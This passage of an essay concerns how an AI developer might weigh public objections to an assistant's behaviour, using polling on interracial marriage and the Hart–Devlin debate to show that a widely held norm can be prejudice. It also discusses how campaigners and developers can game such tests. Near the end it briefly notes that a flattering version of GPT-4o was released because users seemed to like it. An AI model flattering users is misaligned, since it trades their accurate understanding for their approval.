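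Willingness to make sacrifices for a norm is already part of reflective endorsement, so giving it a separate ratio would count the same evidence twice. But it can make the reflection test stricter. Instead of just describing permission requests, the developer could turn them on for 1,000 randomly chosen users and see how many keep them after a month. Keeping them is stronger evidence of endorsement than telling an interviewer that one wouldn't mind them. But some users who turn them off may still think the assistant should ask before discussing someone else. It would also be unfair to expect victims to prove their sincerity by paying for protection.

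Proportion is the only one of the three markers that adds something new, and it is most useful for choosing the remedy. For example, people may hold a considered norm against being reminded of old conversations in front of others, while campaigners demand that the developer delete every record. The norm could be real even though the demand is far too broad. A developer that considers only whether to give in will either do too much or reject a reasonable complaint because campaigners asked for too much.

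None of these additions would solve a deeper problem. People can hold a bad norm for a very long time, even when they are accurately informed and holding it puts them at some disadvantage.

### Interracial marriage and lasting prejudice

American opinion on marriage between Black and White people is the clearest case in which the markers could have misled someone. When Gallup first asked about it in 1958, 4 percent of Americans approved. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 1967, but Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that only 20 percent approved in 1968. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that more Americans disapproved than approved until 1983. Approval first reached a majority in 1997.

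The objection easily passes the persistence test. When Mississippi voted in 1987 on repealing its unenforceable ban, 48 percent of voters chose to keep it. In South Carolina, 38 percent did the same in 1998, three decades after the Court's decision. The objection was also consistent with earlier principles, since many opponents had long believed that God intended the races to live apart. No one ran a reflection test, but these voters had heard the opposing arguments for years, and many evidently hadn't changed their minds.

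Agreement across groups is the marker that could have alerted a developer to the problem. In 1968, 17 percent of White adults approved, compared with 56 percent of non-White adults. The national figure showed an overwhelming objection, but a developer that compared the groups would have found that most non-White adults did not share it.

Even that warning might have been missing ten years earlier. Non-White people made up about 11 percent of the population around 1960. If Gallup's 1958 sample matched the population, at most about a third of its non-White respondents approved, even if every approving answer came from them. Some of the rest may have had no opinion or been wary of telling a stranger what they thought. Race was also only a rough guide to who had a stake in the question. Couples who wanted to marry had the most to lose, and there were too few of them to show up in a national poll.

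A simple reversal test, such as switching the races in a survey question, would not have revealed what was wrong with Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, because the law punished the White spouse as well as the Black one. Virginia argued that the law therefore treated the races equally. In *Loving v. Virginia*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because the law's purpose was to maintain white supremacy.

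The threshold formula also fails here because it assumes that ignoring a considered norm does harm. A company that ignored this one would have helped couples. The developer therefore has to ask whether the norm is justified before assigning a value to C2.

### The moral argument that polling can't replace

Devlin argued in his lecture that a society may use criminal law to enforce its morality, and that an ordinary juror's feelings, including indignation and disgust, show what that morality is. The legal philosopher Hart replied that Devlin had confused positive morality, the moral opinions a group in fact holds, with critical morality, the moral opinions people can reasonably defend. The four markers are evidence about positive morality, at least in its more thoughtful form, so even a norm that has all four needs a defense.

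Ronald Dworkin, another critic of Devlin, accepted that a community's morality should count but thought Devlin had misidentified it. Guest (2014), in *Objectivity in Law and Morality*, describes Dworkin's tests as a "sieve" that separates genuine moral positions from mere feeling. People must be able to give a reason for their view, though it needn't be sophisticated. The reason can't be a prejudice, a mistake of fact, an emotional reaction, or something they are only repeating. To illustrate a mistake of fact, Guest borrows Hart's example of the emperor Justinian, who condemned homosexuality because he thought it caused earthquakes.

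These tests are easy to apply to a backlash. An interviewer can ask why the assistant's behavior is wrong, check any factual claim in the answer, and ask whether the person would still think so if nobody else did. But the interviewer should make allowances for people who apply a standard consistently without being able to explain it. The tests are weakest where the developer most needs help. Guest concedes that people may disagree about what counts as prejudice, and he leaves open whether some religious reasons deserve special treatment. An opponent of interracial marriage who sincerely cited scripture as a reason might pass every test except the one for prejudice.

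The developer therefore has to argue about the content of the norm. It should identify whom the behavior wrongs, what it does to them, and how complying with the objection would affect everyone else. Suppose one group objects that an assistant reveals confidences, and another objects that it helps two men plan their wedding. The first group can point to someone whose trust the assistant betrayed. The second can point to its own offense and perhaps to a religious rule the couple don't accept, and complying would deny the couple help that other couples get. Even if the second objection is just as firm, old and widespread, it gives the developer a much weaker reason to comply.

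An objection can be valid even when there is no clear victim. People may reasonably condemn an imitation of a dead man's voice even though he will never know. But when a norm would restrict some people and protect nobody in particular, its supporters need a reason that those people could recognize as more than dislike.

The developer's own staff may share the prejudice. In 1958, people making this judgment at almost any American company would probably have agreed with the majority. The developer should therefore write down its argument, publish it, and invite responses from the people the norm would restrict. It may still get the answer wrong, but others will be able to see where.

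### Gaming the markers and delaying a decision

Once a developer announces how it judges backlashes, people who want a particular result will adapt. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. If eight weeks of objections count as persistence, campaigners will plan an eight-week campaign. They can save their best examples for week seven, mark anniversaries, or pay for accounts that keep posting a hashtag.

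A random panel is harder to manipulate than a hashtag, because campaigners don't know who is in it. They can still influence its members by persuading the public, but that is legitimate. Campaigners might also publish a broad principle now to cite in the next backlash. The developer can ask whether ordinary people held the principle before the campaign began.

Organization doesn't prove that an objection is insincere. Goode and Ben-Yehuda distinguished panics by their source, and EBSCO's overview calls the three types interest-group, elite-engineered and grassroots. A developer could mistakenly treat every backlash with an interest group behind it as artificial. Civil rights lawyers organized the challenge to Virginia's marriage ban, but the couple they represented had a real grievance. When campaigners keep a protest going, it is sensible to set the ratio for continued posting close to 1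 and look at the other evidence.

Developers have more opportunities than campaigners to abuse this method because they choose the figures. A developer that doesn't want to change anything could start from a prior of 10 percent, halve each of the four ratios, and treat the two possible errors as equally bad, which sets the threshold at 50 percent. Each step would look respectable, but the evidence that gave 96 percent would now give 29 percent, too low to require a change. "Wait and see" is even easier to abuse, because it requires no figures and people may give up complaining while the developer waits.

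A developer can limit its bias toward its own product by choosing the prior, the likelihood ratios and the weight given to each kind of error before the results arrive, and having someone with no stake in the product check them. It should also set a date for the decision and a default outcome if it misses that date. If the default is to adopt the change that objectors want, delay no longer helps the company. Applying that default to every complaint would be too generous, but it is reasonable once the evidence has passed an agreed minimum.

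A company should also apply the same standard of evidence to withdrawing a behavior as to launching it. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users in a short test seemed to like it. A company that launches a behavior on the basis of brief approval can't fairly demand months of considered objection before withdrawing it.

### When the change alters what people accept

Even an honest developer affects the opinions it is trying to measure. If it keeps the assistant's memory, people may get used to it and stop objecting. If it adds permission requests, people may come to expect them and, a year later, be shocked by a rival that doesn't ask. Either decision can end up looking right because it helped create the opinions that support it.

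American approval of interracial marriage kept rising after the Court ended the bans. Greater familiarity with such couples, new generations and the civil rights movement may all have contributed, and Gallup's figures can't separate their effects. Some changes that people come to accept are improvements, so the developer can't avoid the problem by always preferring the earlier opinion. Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI system should follow when people's moral views change. Their possible answers include the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, and neither, depending on whether the change was legitimate or just noise.

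People's old answers also become less reliable over time. Keswani and colleagues trained models on people's choices about who should get a kidney, and found that the models' predictions got worse over time for participants whose answers and way of deciding were both unstable. A developer that settled a question two years ago should ask people again, particularly if its own product has since changed what they are used to.

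For behavior that does little harm, the developer can test how much its own choice of version shapes opinion. It can randomly give some users a version that asks permission before sending reminders and others a version that doesn't, then ask both groups about both versions three months later. If 70 percent of each group say it is wrong to send reminders without asking, habit probably doesn't explain the objection. If each group approves of the version it has, that approval mostly reflects what people are used to, and the developer has to decide by comparing how each version affects people.
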